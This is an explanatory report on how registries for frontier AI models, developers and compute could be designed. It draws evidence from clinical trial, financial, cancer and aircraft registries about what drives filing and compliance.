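# Public registries for AI models and compute: what makes a registry get used

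## Registries, frontier models and compute: the basic terms

A registry is a central list in which people or firms must or may record something that an authority wants to keep track of. There are registries of land, companies, medical devices, clinical trials and hazardous chemicals. Governments and researchers have now also set up or proposed registries of the AI systems that public bodies use, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the machines that do the computing for AI.

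A legal duty to file does not guarantee a useful registry. Some registries stay nearly empty, as Europe's database of orphan works did (these are works still in copyright whose owners nobody can find). Others fill up with unchecked entries that turn out to be wrong. Still others are full but mostly unread. US banks must report any customer's cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and they filed about 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the main government portal, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Anyone designing an AI registry has to work out why people fill in and consult some registries and ignore others.

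### The parts of a registry

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a registry as a centralised database that holds information about particular products, services or economic actors. That definition is right but loose, so it helps to define a registry's parts. The keeper is the authority that runs the registry, or the body it appoints to do so. The registrant is the person or firm that files. The entry is the set of facts filed, usually with an identifier, which is a unique and lasting code for matching the entry with other records. The trigger is the event or condition that creates the duty to file. The effect is whatever changes once the entry exists, and the readers are the people allowed to see it.

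The EU's chemicals law, REACH, which McKernon and colleagues use as a precedent, has most of these elements. The European Chemicals Agency is the keeper. The registrants are firms that make or import a chemical, and the trigger is a quantity above one tonne a year. The entry gives the chemical's identity, its uses and its safety and toxicity data, which the agency and national authorities evaluate.

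Effects vary more than anything else on that list. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI agents, contrasts two of them. Under the Torrens system of land registration, the entry creates the title to the land. On a register of security interests in personal property, such as a lender's claim on a car, the entry determines the priority of a claim that already exists. Both are legal effects in the strict sense, because a right or status exists, or takes priority, only once someone has made the entry. Other effects are looser, such as when a company that registers has to name an agent who can accept legal papers, which makes the company easier to sue. A hospital that sends its cases to the US National Cancer Database gains no right from any single entry, but it must file to keep its accreditation as a cancer centre. If an entry brings the registrant no benefit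 at all, the registry's keeper has to find those who haven't registered.

### Licences, disclosures, incident reports and outside databases

The standard distinction between a registry and a licence comes from the economist Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). In his terms, registration requires people who engage in some activity to list their names, and nobody willing to do so can be turned away. Under certification, the government attests to a person's skill but lets uncertified people practise too, as with accountants in most US states at the time. A licence requires approval, normally after some test of competence, and practising without one is an offence.

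A registry is harder to tell from a licence when a law forbids anyone unregistered from operating, or forbids others to deal with them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) proposed for large AI models. Such a scheme is still a registry if it accepts everyone who files a complete and truthful entry. It becomes a licence once the keeper can refuse an applicant on a judgement about safety. Friedman argued that "registration tends to be the first step toward certification and licensure" because established members of a trade gain from keeping newcomers out and will push for licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a first step toward excessive regulation, but they list licensing and mandatory off switches among the measures it could later support, which gives developers some reason to be wary.

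A registry differs from both a disclosure on a firm's own website and an incident report. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires both. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on its website giving the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. The largest developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. These reports are not collected in one place, so a reader has to know which websites to visit and has no list of developers that published nothing. The act also gives developers 72 hours to tell a state office about a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that leads to someone's injury. Because these reports cover only incidents, they leave out developers that have had none and developers that hide theirs.

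The same act sets up a registry of large developers, which has opened ahead of a 1 January 2027 deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registration is a less familiar tool in this field. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois under three headings (transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting) and does not include registration among them.

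Outsiders also compile databases. The research group Epoch AI, for instance, keeps public lists of notable AI models and estimates how much computing went into each, using papers, company statements and known details of the hardware. Such a group can cover firms in any country, even those that would prefer to be left out, but firms have no duty to file with it and it can't demand missing figures. Its database may be most useful to the keeper of an official registry as an independent count of the models that ought to be registered.

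The phrase "model registry" is also confusing because software engineers use it for a company's private store of trained models, where they track versions. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group that surveyed AI regulation, treats these private stores as a separate subject, as does the rest of the governance literature.

### A list that only officials can read

Some registries, such as the US database of company owners, are closed to the public. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who control a company or hold at least 25% of it, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN must keep the information in a secure, non-public database. Government agencies can apply for access under a written agreement, and a bank can see a company's entry if the company consents.

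FinCEN's database has all the parts of a registry: a keeper, companies that file, a trigger (forming a company or registering it to do business), and an entry with each owner's name, date of birth, address and identity document number. The main argument against calling it one is that suppliers and customers cannot check whether a company has filed, which rules out most gatekeepers (third parties who refuse to deal with anyone unregistered). But the list exists whoever may read it, and Convergence Analysis also counts regulator-only lists as registries. A workable test is whether the keeper can look up a named firm and discover that it is missing. FinCEN can do that, so its database qualifies. Confidential letters about risk would not qualify, even if every large AI developer sent one, because they would record each firm's findings rather than list firms or models.

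A drawback of closing the list is that its use then depends on a few readers. FinCEN gave six federal law enforcement agencies access in a pilot. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) found that their searches rose from June to September 2024, dropped sharply in October and stayed generally low through March 2026. Three of the six agencies have left the pilot. FinCEN officials attributed the decline to lawsuits, programme changes and a March 2025 rule that exempted all US companies from reporting. But the two court rulings in GAO's account came in December 2024 and January 2025, so the rulings and the exemption explain why searches stayed low better than they explain the October drop.

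### Frontier models, training runs, chips and data centres

The AI models these registries concern are very large files of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by running examples through the model, measuring how far off its output is, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. A training run is one continuous or connected stretch of this process. Developers usually then train the model further, either on narrower material (fine-tuning) or by having it attempt tasks and scoring the results (reinforcement learning).

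The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The total number of operations in a training run is easy to confuse with the number a machine can perform each second. A 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, used both measures. According to Convergence Analysis, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running at that maximum, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. In practice, training reaches perhaps 40% of a cluster's theoretical speed, so it would take about a month.

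An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that developers bought in very large quantities, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. One H100 working at 40% of that speed would need almost 8,000 years to complete 10^26 operations. Developers therefore link tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in data centres, buildings equipped with the power supply, cooling and network cables the chips need. People in the field use "compute" to mean either the operations or the hardware that performs them.

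A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators tend to use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The New York State Legislature set its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The model must also have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. Compute is only a proxy for what lawmakers care about. McKernon and colleagues defend using it, along with model size and the amount of training data, arguing that direct tests of capability were not yet good enough in 2024 to support a legal definition.

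Governments want to know who has frontier models and compute for reasons similar to those in Friedman's first example of a registration that might be justified, which was for shops that sell firearms. After a crime, the police want to know who had access to guns, and beforehand they want to keep guns away from likely criminals. Friedman added that a possible benefit is not enough to justify registration until it has been weighed against the costs. With frontier AI, officials have mostly depended on whatever developers chose to tell them, and according to the findings at the start of the RAISE Act, not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. With a registry, officials would know which models a given rule applies to and whom to call in an emergency.

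Chips and data centres are also easier to track than models. A model's weights can be copied onto a drive, but a building full of chips is hard to move and uses a great deal of electricity. Officials who know where the chips are know who could carry out a large training run, whether or not anyone has announced one. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and enforcing those restrictions requires finding out where chips end up after the sale.

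Existing and proposed AI registries differ in what they list. Some list AI systems that public bodies use, and others list frontier developers or their models. There are also proposals to register AI chips and data centres, and to have developers declare their training runs so that inspectors can compare the declarations with the computing the chips could have done.

### Coverage, timeliness, accuracy and use

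Cancer researchers have an established framework, published by Bray and Parkin in 2009, for judging a registry by its completeness, comparability, timeliness and validity. *The National Cancer Database Conforms to the Standardized Framework* (Palis, Janczewski and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the US database mentioned above, which receives records from about 1,500 hospitals. Much of the framework also applies to other fields, under plainer names.

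Coverage is the share of things that should be in a registry that are in it. The cancer database held 6,828,507 cases from 2016 to 2020, or 73.7% of all cases nationwide. Palis and colleagues could calculate that share only because US law separately requires hospitals and doctors to report cancers to other registries, which supplied the denominator, the number of cases that should have been in the database. Few registries have such a source, and the denominator can also change. FinCEN's rule of March 2025 cut the number of companies required to report from about 32.5 million to about 124,000, all of them foreign. A year later, GAO found that the database held some 16.4 million reports, only about 15,000 of them from foreign companies. Coverage under the current rule is therefore at most about 12%, and could be lower because some companies may have filed more than once. The law no longer requires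 almost any of the other reports in the database.

Timeliness is how soon an entry appears after the event that triggers it, and how soon it is updated when the facts change. Hospitals' compliance with the cancer database's standard for timely submission was 92.7%. Delays are less tolerable in AI, because an entry a year late may describe a model its developer has already replaced.

Accuracy is the share of entries that match the facts. It is the hardest of these to measure because someone has to check the entries against the facts. The 94.2% that Palis and colleagues report under this heading is the rate at which hospitals complied with procedures for re-checking their records. That is good evidence of care, but it does not measure how many records were right. Many registries lack even this evidence because they run on self-declared data, which the keeper accepts as the registrant wrote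 it.

Use means that somebody consults the entries and does something with them. The cancer framework doesn't measure this. Its remaining item is comparability, whether figures from different places and years mean the same thing. Use is hard to count, as the bank reports show. Agencies opened about one report in twenty through the portal, but Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* suggests wider use: in 66.8% of investigations by the US tax agency's criminal branch, the main suspect had at least one of these reports on file. Both figures can be true because an investigator needs only a few reports out of millions, and neither figure measures whether a report changed the outcome of a case.

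Whether a registry's use is measured by the share of reports opened or by the decisions that drew on them can affect where a reporting threshold is set. GAO calculates that raising the $10,000 threshold in line with inflation, to about $72,880, would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014. It would also have eliminated reports under $20,000 on main suspects in nearly half of the investigations that the tax agency's criminal branch opened in fiscal 2025. If most reports go unread, the share opened could make the higher threshold look like an easy saving despite that loss. For a registry of a few dozen AI developers, it would be better to count the decisions that drew on an entry. The share of entries opened would be close to useless as a measure, since one official could open them all in a morning.

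## Compliance: what clinical trial registries show

Compliance is the share of registrants with a duty who carried it out, whereas coverage is a property of the registry itself. Clinical trials are good for studying compliance because their registries are public, the duties have deadlines, and outsiders have audited the registries repeatedly.

A clinical trial is a study in which researchers give people a treatment and measure what happens to them. The sponsor, usually a drug company, university or hospital, is responsible for the trial and its registry entry. Many trials are never published in a journal. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) cites a review that put the odds of publication 2.8 times higher for studies with statistically significant results. A registry entry made before a trial starts records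 that the trial exists, whatever its results.

A clinical trial's sponsor must register the trial, do so on time, and report results by a later deadline for the outcomes it named at the start. A sponsor can meet one of these duties and fail another. Medical journals require registration before the first participant enrols, while US law allows 21 days afterwards, according to *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, a survey of American academic organisations.

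An auditor needs different data to measure compliance with each duty. The registration rate is a share of all trials the rule covers, including unregistered ones, so an auditor can't calculate it from the registry alone. To check whether trials were registered on time, an auditor needs their true start dates. The reporting rate for results is a share of the registered trials whose reporting deadline has passed. An auditor can count those trials from the registry's entries if sponsors have filled in the completion dates and the law is clear about which trials it covers.

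A compliance rate can mean the share of trials registered in advance or the share with results posted, and the two can differ a lot for the same group of trials. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials at seven universities, with primary completion dates from 2014 to 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and had posted summary results in a registry for 46%.

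Neither figure shows whether the reported results were for the outcomes originally registered. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* examined randomised trials published in the first journals to require registration. In 17% of these trials, the registered primary outcome (the main thing the trial sets out to measure) changed substantively between the first registry entry and publication.

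### ClinicalTrials.gov and the journal editors' rule

The US National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000 to carry out a 1997 law. The law required sponsors to register trials that tested a drug's effectiveness against a serious or life-threatening condition, if the trials ran under an investigational new drug application. Sponsors file this application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, for permission to test a drug on people. The registry also accepted any other trial, from any country.

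Five years later the registry held 13,153 records, most of them from the government. Federal agencies had registered almost four-fifths of the interventional trials, which assign people a treatment rather than just observe them. Sim and Detmer (2005) observed in *Beyond Trial Registration* that compliance had been incomplete even where a law required registration.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a small group that includes the editors of leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. For trials that began enrolling on or after 1 July 2005, sponsors had to register before the first participant joined. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. The registry had to be free to read, belong to a non-profit body and require a minimum set of facts. In 2004 only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified, according to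 *The ICMJE and URM*. The committee could not fine anyone, but its members controlled publication in leading journals, which researchers badly wanted.

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, compared the registry's contents about four months before the September deadline and four weeks after it. All three worked at the library that runs the registry. Total records rose by 73%, to 22,714. The interventional trials among them broke down as follows.

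| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | 1.1 times |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | 2.3 times |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | 17.7 times |
| All interventional trials | 11,025 | 19,355 | 1.8 times |

The number of organisations filing rose from 667 to 1,969, but many entries gave little information. A sponsor could meet the requirement to have an entry while disclosing almost nothing. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 drug trials had a phrase such as "investigational drug" where the drug's name belonged. Merck had fixed all but one of its vague entries by October, but GlaxoSmithKline still had them in 21% of its records. Companies filled in the optional primary outcome field for 76% of the trials they added over the summer, but Novartis did so for only 8 of its 239. Zarin and colleagues graded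 657 of these outcome entries from the ten largest drug companies, and only 31% gave both a specific measure and the time when researchers would take it.

### Did the rule cause the rise?

Registrations rose between May and October 2005, but a before-and-after comparison can't by itself establish why, because much else was changing for drug companies at the time. GlaxoSmithKline had settled a lawsuit in 2004 over trial results showing that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children. Merck had withdrawn the painkiller Vioxx because of heart risks. Members of both houses of Congress introduced bills in 2005 on access to clinical trials, and drug industry associations published a joint position on disclosure that January. Filing also became slightly easier in June 2005, when the registry stopped requiring a primary outcome from most non-commercial sponsors.

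Still, several details suggest that the editors caused the increase. Most of it came in the weeks around 13 September, a date with no significance in Congress or the courts. Companies' entries for trials outside the investigational new drug system, which no US law required them to register, rose from 77 to 1,348. Public anger at drug companies might explain some of that rise, but it does not easily explain a seventeenfold rise among universities and foundations. About half of the trials these non-commercial sponsors added were outside the United States, where a bill in Congress would have had little force.

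*Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* examined a Japanese registry from June 2005 onward and found that registrations there also peaked in September 2005. American scandals and legislation can't easily explain that. But monthly registrations then fell below 40 and stayed there for about two and a half years. Part of the peak was evidently a backlog of trials already under way, which sponsors could register only once. In April 2007, midway through that period, Japan's health ministry began requiring applicants for certain grants to register their trials, but this didn't immediately bring monthly registrations back above 40.

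Registrations in the United States held up better. Zarin, Ide and colleagues counted 36,249 registered trials in *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (May 2007), published before Congress passed its next law on the subject. That implies roughly 700 new entries a month since October 2005, compared with a little over 200 a month from the registry's opening to May 2005. The World Health Organization had also endorsed registration by then, so the editors' rule can't explain all of the increase. The rule very probably caused the September spike and probably a large part of the lasting rise, though the evidence for the lasting rise is thinner. Other journals adopted the rule at different dates, so a stronger test would compare registration among the trials each journal published before and after adopting it.

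None of this shows how many trials remained unregistered. Zarin and colleagues acknowledged that they could not judge compliance with the editors' policy without knowing how many trials there were overall. Later researchers partly solved this problem by starting from published trials and looking for their registry entries. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites two such studies. One found that 28% of the trials published in ten of the highest-impact journals were unregistered, and the other found that 39% were unregistered in a sample from a general index of medical papers. Published papers are a usable denominator, but they leave out trials that were neither registered nor published, which are the ones registration was supposed to expose. Outside databases of AI models have a similar weakness when used as a denominator, because they may also be missing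 models that nobody announced.

### The 2007 US law and the audit of results

Congress went further in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which required sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date. That is the date when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome from the last participant. The requirement covers most US-linked trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, but not the earliest safety trials or small feasibility studies of devices. The library added a results database in 2008 (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2011, *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*). Registrations kept rising, and Kirillova (2012) counted 118,602 by the start of 2012 in *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*

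Results came in much more slowly, but for ten years nobody outside government could measure exactly how slowly. Prayle, Hurley and Smyth (2012), in *Compliance with mandatory reporting of clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that 22% of due trials had reported results. In 2015, Anderson and colleagues found that 13.4% had reported within a year and 38.3% at any time. Both teams counted some trials that the law did not cover, because the act was ambiguous and the registry lacked the fields needed to identify them. The final rule, a regulation in force from January 2017, defined which trials were covered and tied the criteria to specific fields in each entry. The first trials under it came due in January 2018.

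DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) audited compliance in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* by downloading the entire registry and writing software to apply the rule's criteria to every entry. The registry held 316,342 trials on 16 September 2019. They removed 294,817 that the law didn't cover, 16,650 that weren't yet due and 666 whose sponsors had official permission to delay. This left 4,209 trials, about 1.3% of the registry, as the denominator for the compliance rate.

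Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials (40.9%) and at any time for 2,686 (63.8%). The remaining 1,523 had no results. The median time to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. The monthly on-time rate had been flat since July 2018, so sponsors showed no sign of getting used to the rule.

After adjustment for other differences, the most experienced sponsors, measured by number of registered trials, had almost twelve times the odds of reporting on time that the least experienced had. Companies had about three times the odds of universities and other non-commercial sponsors outside the US government. The US government's own trials had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%.

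DeVito and colleagues left out trials whose status was doubtful, so their count of 2,487 breaches is conservative. They also took each sponsor's dates at face value. This weakness is limited because the law holds sponsors to the dates they have entered, even if those are wrong or out of date, so a sponsor whose careless entry makes a trial look overdue is still in breach. The audit could not detect trials that should have been registered but weren't, so its 40.9% is the reporting rate only among trials whose sponsors had registered them.

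Measured compliance can depend heavily on which trials are counted as due to report. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials that had finished more than 395 days earlier and had no results in the American registry as of October 2020. That is a very poor record under the World Health Organization's recommended practice, but only four of the trials appeared to fall under the US reporting law, so the universities had hardly broken any legal rules. The true number may be higher than four, because a federal court had ruled in February 2020 that the law also covered older trials, and the tracking software did not yet account for the ruling.

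### The European registers

The European Union had a simpler rule. Sponsors had to post results within 12 months for nearly every drug trial on the EU Clinical Trials Register, which covers trials since 2004. The main exception was phase I trials, the earliest tests in people, unless they were part of a programme for children's medicines. Software delays pushed the final compliance date to 21 December 2016. "There has never been a rule as simple and clear as this," according to the EU Trials Tracker, a public website that ranks sponsors by compliance.

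Goldacre and colleagues audited the register in January 2018 and found that sponsors had reported results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials with results due. Commercial sponsors had reported results for 68.1% of their trials and other sponsors for 11.0%, a much wider gap than in the United States.

Although the rules were clear, the auditors could not tell whether results were due for 3,392 of the 11,531 trials marked as finished in every country, because those trials had no completion date. Only 22.1% of the otherwise eligible trials in this group had results. If all of those eligible trials were due, the overall reporting rate would drop from 49.5% to about 41%. In effect, a sponsor could keep a trial out of the count by leaving its completion date blank, which would have been harder under the American rule on liability for entries.

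Reporting then improved. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the register, listed 31.8% of verifiably due trials as missing results in July 2019, according to *European regulators fire warning shot over 5,855 missing clinical trial results* (2019) by TranspariMED, a campaign group that publishes rankings of sponsors. Iacobucci (2021) reported in *European regulators urged to crack down on missing clinical trial results* that almost 30% were still missing results in May 2021. TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, later wrote in Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* that the share of European trials with reported results rose from 50% to 84% over six years, even though the rule was a guideline that regulators had no power to enforce.

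The EU has since opened a new register under a binding law, which national regulators in 30 countries are responsible for enforcing. It has started no better than the old one did. As of November 2025, results for 234 trials had come due. Sponsors had reported 116 fully and on time, just under half, and another 20 late, according to TranspariMED's *European health groups demand action on missing clinical trial results*. The other 98 lacked some or all of what the law requires. Some sponsors had uploaded "results" documents that omitted participant numbers or data on the main outcome, or that described the analysis as still in progress, according to Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026). Software that only checks for a file would count these trials as compliant. The sample is small and covers only the first months in which results were due,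 so the rate could change quickly.

### Reminders and public pressure

Bruckner credits the earlier European improvement to what he calls nudging. Since September 2018, the EMA had been sending monthly reminders to sponsors with missing results, according to its *Call for all sponsors to publish clinical trial results in EU database*. Norman Lamb, who chaired a British parliamentary committee, wrote to the country's main non-commercial sponsors, and their reporting rates rose sharply although he had no power to punish them. Campaigners were also publishing rankings over the same period.

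No comparison group exists for any of this, and Bruckner's organisation was one of the campaigners. His own figures are also a reason for caution, because American reporting rose from 50% to 76% over the same six years without a comparable campaign of official reminders. Europe's gain of 34 percentage points was therefore about 8 points larger than America's.

Randomised trials give firmer evidence that reminders work, at least a little. *Clinical Trials Results Reporting Improved with Email Reminders* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2014) summarises an experiment by Maruani and colleagues. They chose trials that tested drugs already on the market, had at least one American site and had stopped recruiting, and randomly assigned some to receive a personal email. The email looked like a survey asking why the results were late, but was meant to remind the recipient of the law. After three months,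 19% of the trials in the email group had posted results, against 13% of the others. After six months the figures were 24% and 14%. That is a large effect for an email, but about three-quarters of the trials in the email group still had no results posted.

A German registry ran a similar experiment on registration itself. Researchers had left 756 entries there unfinished, even though the registry had been sending automatic reminders every few months. According to TranspariMED, the study divided these entries at random into three groups, and the owners of entries in at least one group received a one-off email with an explanation. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* reports that five weeks later, 11% of the entries whose owners got an email were complete, compared with 4% of those whose owners were not contacted. Both experiments suggest that a minority of late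 filers had simply forgotten or not understood the duty, and that something else kept most of them from filing.

### American enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with missing results. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019, but they could find no case in which the FDA had imposed a fine.

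Little had changed by 2026. The agency usually begins with a "pre-notice", a letter that describes a possible violation and asks the sponsor to correct it. If that fails, it can send a formal notice of noncompliance, and it can impose fines 30 days later. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. As of July 2026, the FDA's own list, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, showed no penalty against any of the eight. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reported that, after a petition from the student-led group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to commit to fines. In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

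The FDA has also tried reminders on a much larger scale. On 30 March 2026 it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials (FDA 2026). Its internal analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the studies that were highly likely to fall under the law. That is modestly lower than the 36.2% in the 2019 audit, but the two figures may have quite different denominators. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency did not disclose which period it had examined. The agency also gave no on-time rate. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford continues the count that DeVito and colleagues began. Its website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists overdue trials by sponsor alongside the fines the government could have imposed.

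### Why registration and results diverged

So one registry, with largely the same sponsors filing, had a boom in registrations and a chronic shortage of results. The most likely reason is that journals enforced registration and left the reporting of results to the FDA. A good journal may reject a paper because the trial wasn't registered, but it will readily publish one whose results haven't been posted in the registry. The California figures are consistent with this explanation, since 69% of the trials had journal articles and only 46% had summary results in a registry. Many of those researchers had clearly analysed their data and written it up but had not also entered it in a registry, which is the form of reporting the law covers.

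Reporting results also takes more work than registering, and it falls due at a worse time. A sponsor registers while planning a trial, with publication still ahead. Results are due a year after the main measurements end, when the money may have run out and the staff may have moved on. The entry must cover the primary and secondary outcomes, every serious adverse event, deaths from any cause and the participants' basic characteristics. Large companies have departments for this, which helps explain why the number of trials a sponsor runs predicts compliance so well in both the American and European audits. An AI registry that takes an entry at a model's release and then updates for years will probably have most of its trouble with the updates.

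Deliberate concealment plays some part as well. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time of the 2026 reminders, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". The 2019 audit offers limited support for that. Companies reported far more reliably than universities, and their submissions clustered more tightly around the deadline, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. One reading is that universities are mostly late because they are disorganised, while the smaller number of companies that miss the deadline more often do so deliberately. The data can't confirm this, since nobody knows what the missing results contain.

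Sponsors comply better when they still need something from the regulator. The FDA sometimes approves a drug on condition that the company does further studies. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 report, describes research which found that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of these drugs and had published the vast majority of the results. The comparison is loose because the researchers accepted publication anywhere, while the 2007 law requires results to be posted to the registry within a year.

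## Incentives: why anyone files an entry

Drug companies and universities rushed to register their clinical trials when journals threatened to reject the papers, but they were much slower to post results that only a weakly enforced law required. They were weighing what an entry would bring them against what it would cost. The same sum applies to any registry. A firm has reason to file if

b + g + pF > c + e

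Suppose a government opens a registry of AI developers and sets a $100,000 fine for failing to file. At first, there are no gatekeepers. The table defines each symbol and gives invented values for a small developer and a very large one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Small firm | Very large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | Direct benefit of having the entry | $500 | $500 |
| g | Value of the dealings that gatekeepers would otherwise refuse | $0 | $0 |
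| p | Chance that the keeper catches a firm that hasn't filed | 5% | 90% |
| F | Penalty if it does | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| c | Cost of filing, including fees, staff time and legal advice | $6,000 | $50,000 |
| e | Cost of being seen, meaning what the firm loses when others read the entry | $1,000 | $2,000,000 |

For the small firm, the left side is $5,500 and the right side is $7,000. For the large firm, the left side is $90,500 and the right side is $2,050,000, so neither firm files.

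The small firm is close to filing, and the cost of filing, c, is the largest term in its decision. It would file if a shorter form cut c to $4,000, or if the chance of detection rose from 5% to 7%. Even if filing were free, the large firm would be about $1.9 million worse off filing than not filing, because rivals could read its plans in the entry. To get it to file, the keeper could make the sensitive parts confidential, or the legislature could raise the fine to about $2.3 million.

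Suppose that cloud companies refuse to rent chips to unregistered developers. If that access is worth $20,000 to a small firm and $50 million to a large one, both will file. Unlike a fixed fine, the loss from not registering grows with the amount of business that depends on access.

The inequality assumes that a firm knows about the duty and has thought about it, but the reminder experiments with trial sponsors suggest that some sponsors had forgotten. Many firms also obey the law as a matter of policy, without estimating p. Counting that policy as part of b would make the inequality fit any behaviour, so it would predict nothing. The inequality is most useful for comparing cases where one term changes and the others stay roughly the same. It also applies again at each update or renewal, when the terms may be quite different.

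### Legal effect: who gets the money from an aircraft

A bank that lends an airline the price of an aircraft usually takes a claim on the aircraft as security, so that it can have the aircraft sold if the airline stops paying. But aircraft cross borders every day, and national laws differ on whose claim comes first. The Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty, created a type of claim independent of national law, the "international interest", and a single registry to record it. The registry opened in March 2006. Aviareto, a joint venture between the Irish government and the aviation technology company SITA, runs it under a contract with the UN's civil aviation agency.

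Legalblog.ie's *Cape Town Convention* summarises the central rule, which gives a registered interest priority over unregistered interests and those registered later. Suppose Bank A lends $40 million against an aircraft on Monday and doesn't file. Bank B lends $30 million against the same aircraft on Tuesday and files. The airline then fails, and the aircraft sells for $35 million. Bank B recovers its full $30 million, even if it knew about the earlier loan, and Bank A gets the remaining $5 million. If Bank A had filed on Monday, it would have received all $35 million.

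In this example, the missing entry cost Bank A $30 million. Even if the bank had expected only a one in a thousand chance of such a dispute, filing would have been worth $30,000 to it, probably much more than the cost of completing an online form. This benefit is b in the inequality, and it's large enough that p and F hardly matter. The state doesn't need inspectors to look for missing entries, because a lender that fails to file bears the loss itself.

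The rule also encourages lenders to file early. A lender can register a prospective interest before the loan is final, and if the loan goes through, the lender's priority dates from that filing. Lenders can agree among themselves to change the order of priority.

Lenders have a strong reason to read the registry too, since a bank that skips the search may find that its claim ranks behind another creditor's. Aviareto identifies each airframe, engine or helicopter by its manufacturer's name, model and serial number, which stay the same when an aircraft changes owner or country. Engines need their own entries because airlines move them between aircraft.

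Some countries give further rights to those who register. India's 2025 law on interests in aircraft gives creditors the treaty's remedies against an insolvent airline only if they have registered their interest.

Aviareto has passed one million registrations, covering more than half a trillion dollars' worth of assets, according to Blue Sky News' *One million registrations and half a trillion dollars of aircraft assets*. The total has grown since then because lenders have kept filing. Registrations can outnumber aircraft, since one aircraft can have several entries for its airframe, its engines and successive loans. Measuring the registry's coverage would also require knowing how many claims lenders have left unregistered.

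Giving entries legal effect may not get other registries the information they need. Lenders record the facts that protect them, and other lenders want to know those same facts. But a safety regulator may want facts that filers gain no protection from recording.

### Gatekeepers: no code, no trade

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for companies, funds and other organisations that take part in financial transactions. During the 2008 financial crisis, officials struggled to work out quickly who owed what to whom across borders, partly because the same firm appeared under different names in different records. The G20 governments backed a common code in 2011. The Global LEI Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit set up by an international body called the Financial Stability Board, keeps the central database, which anyone can read for free. Competing issuers take applications,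 check them against sources such as company registers, and charge a fee. In 2019 a new code cost $65 or less in almost every country, and annual renewal $50 or less, according to the Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019).

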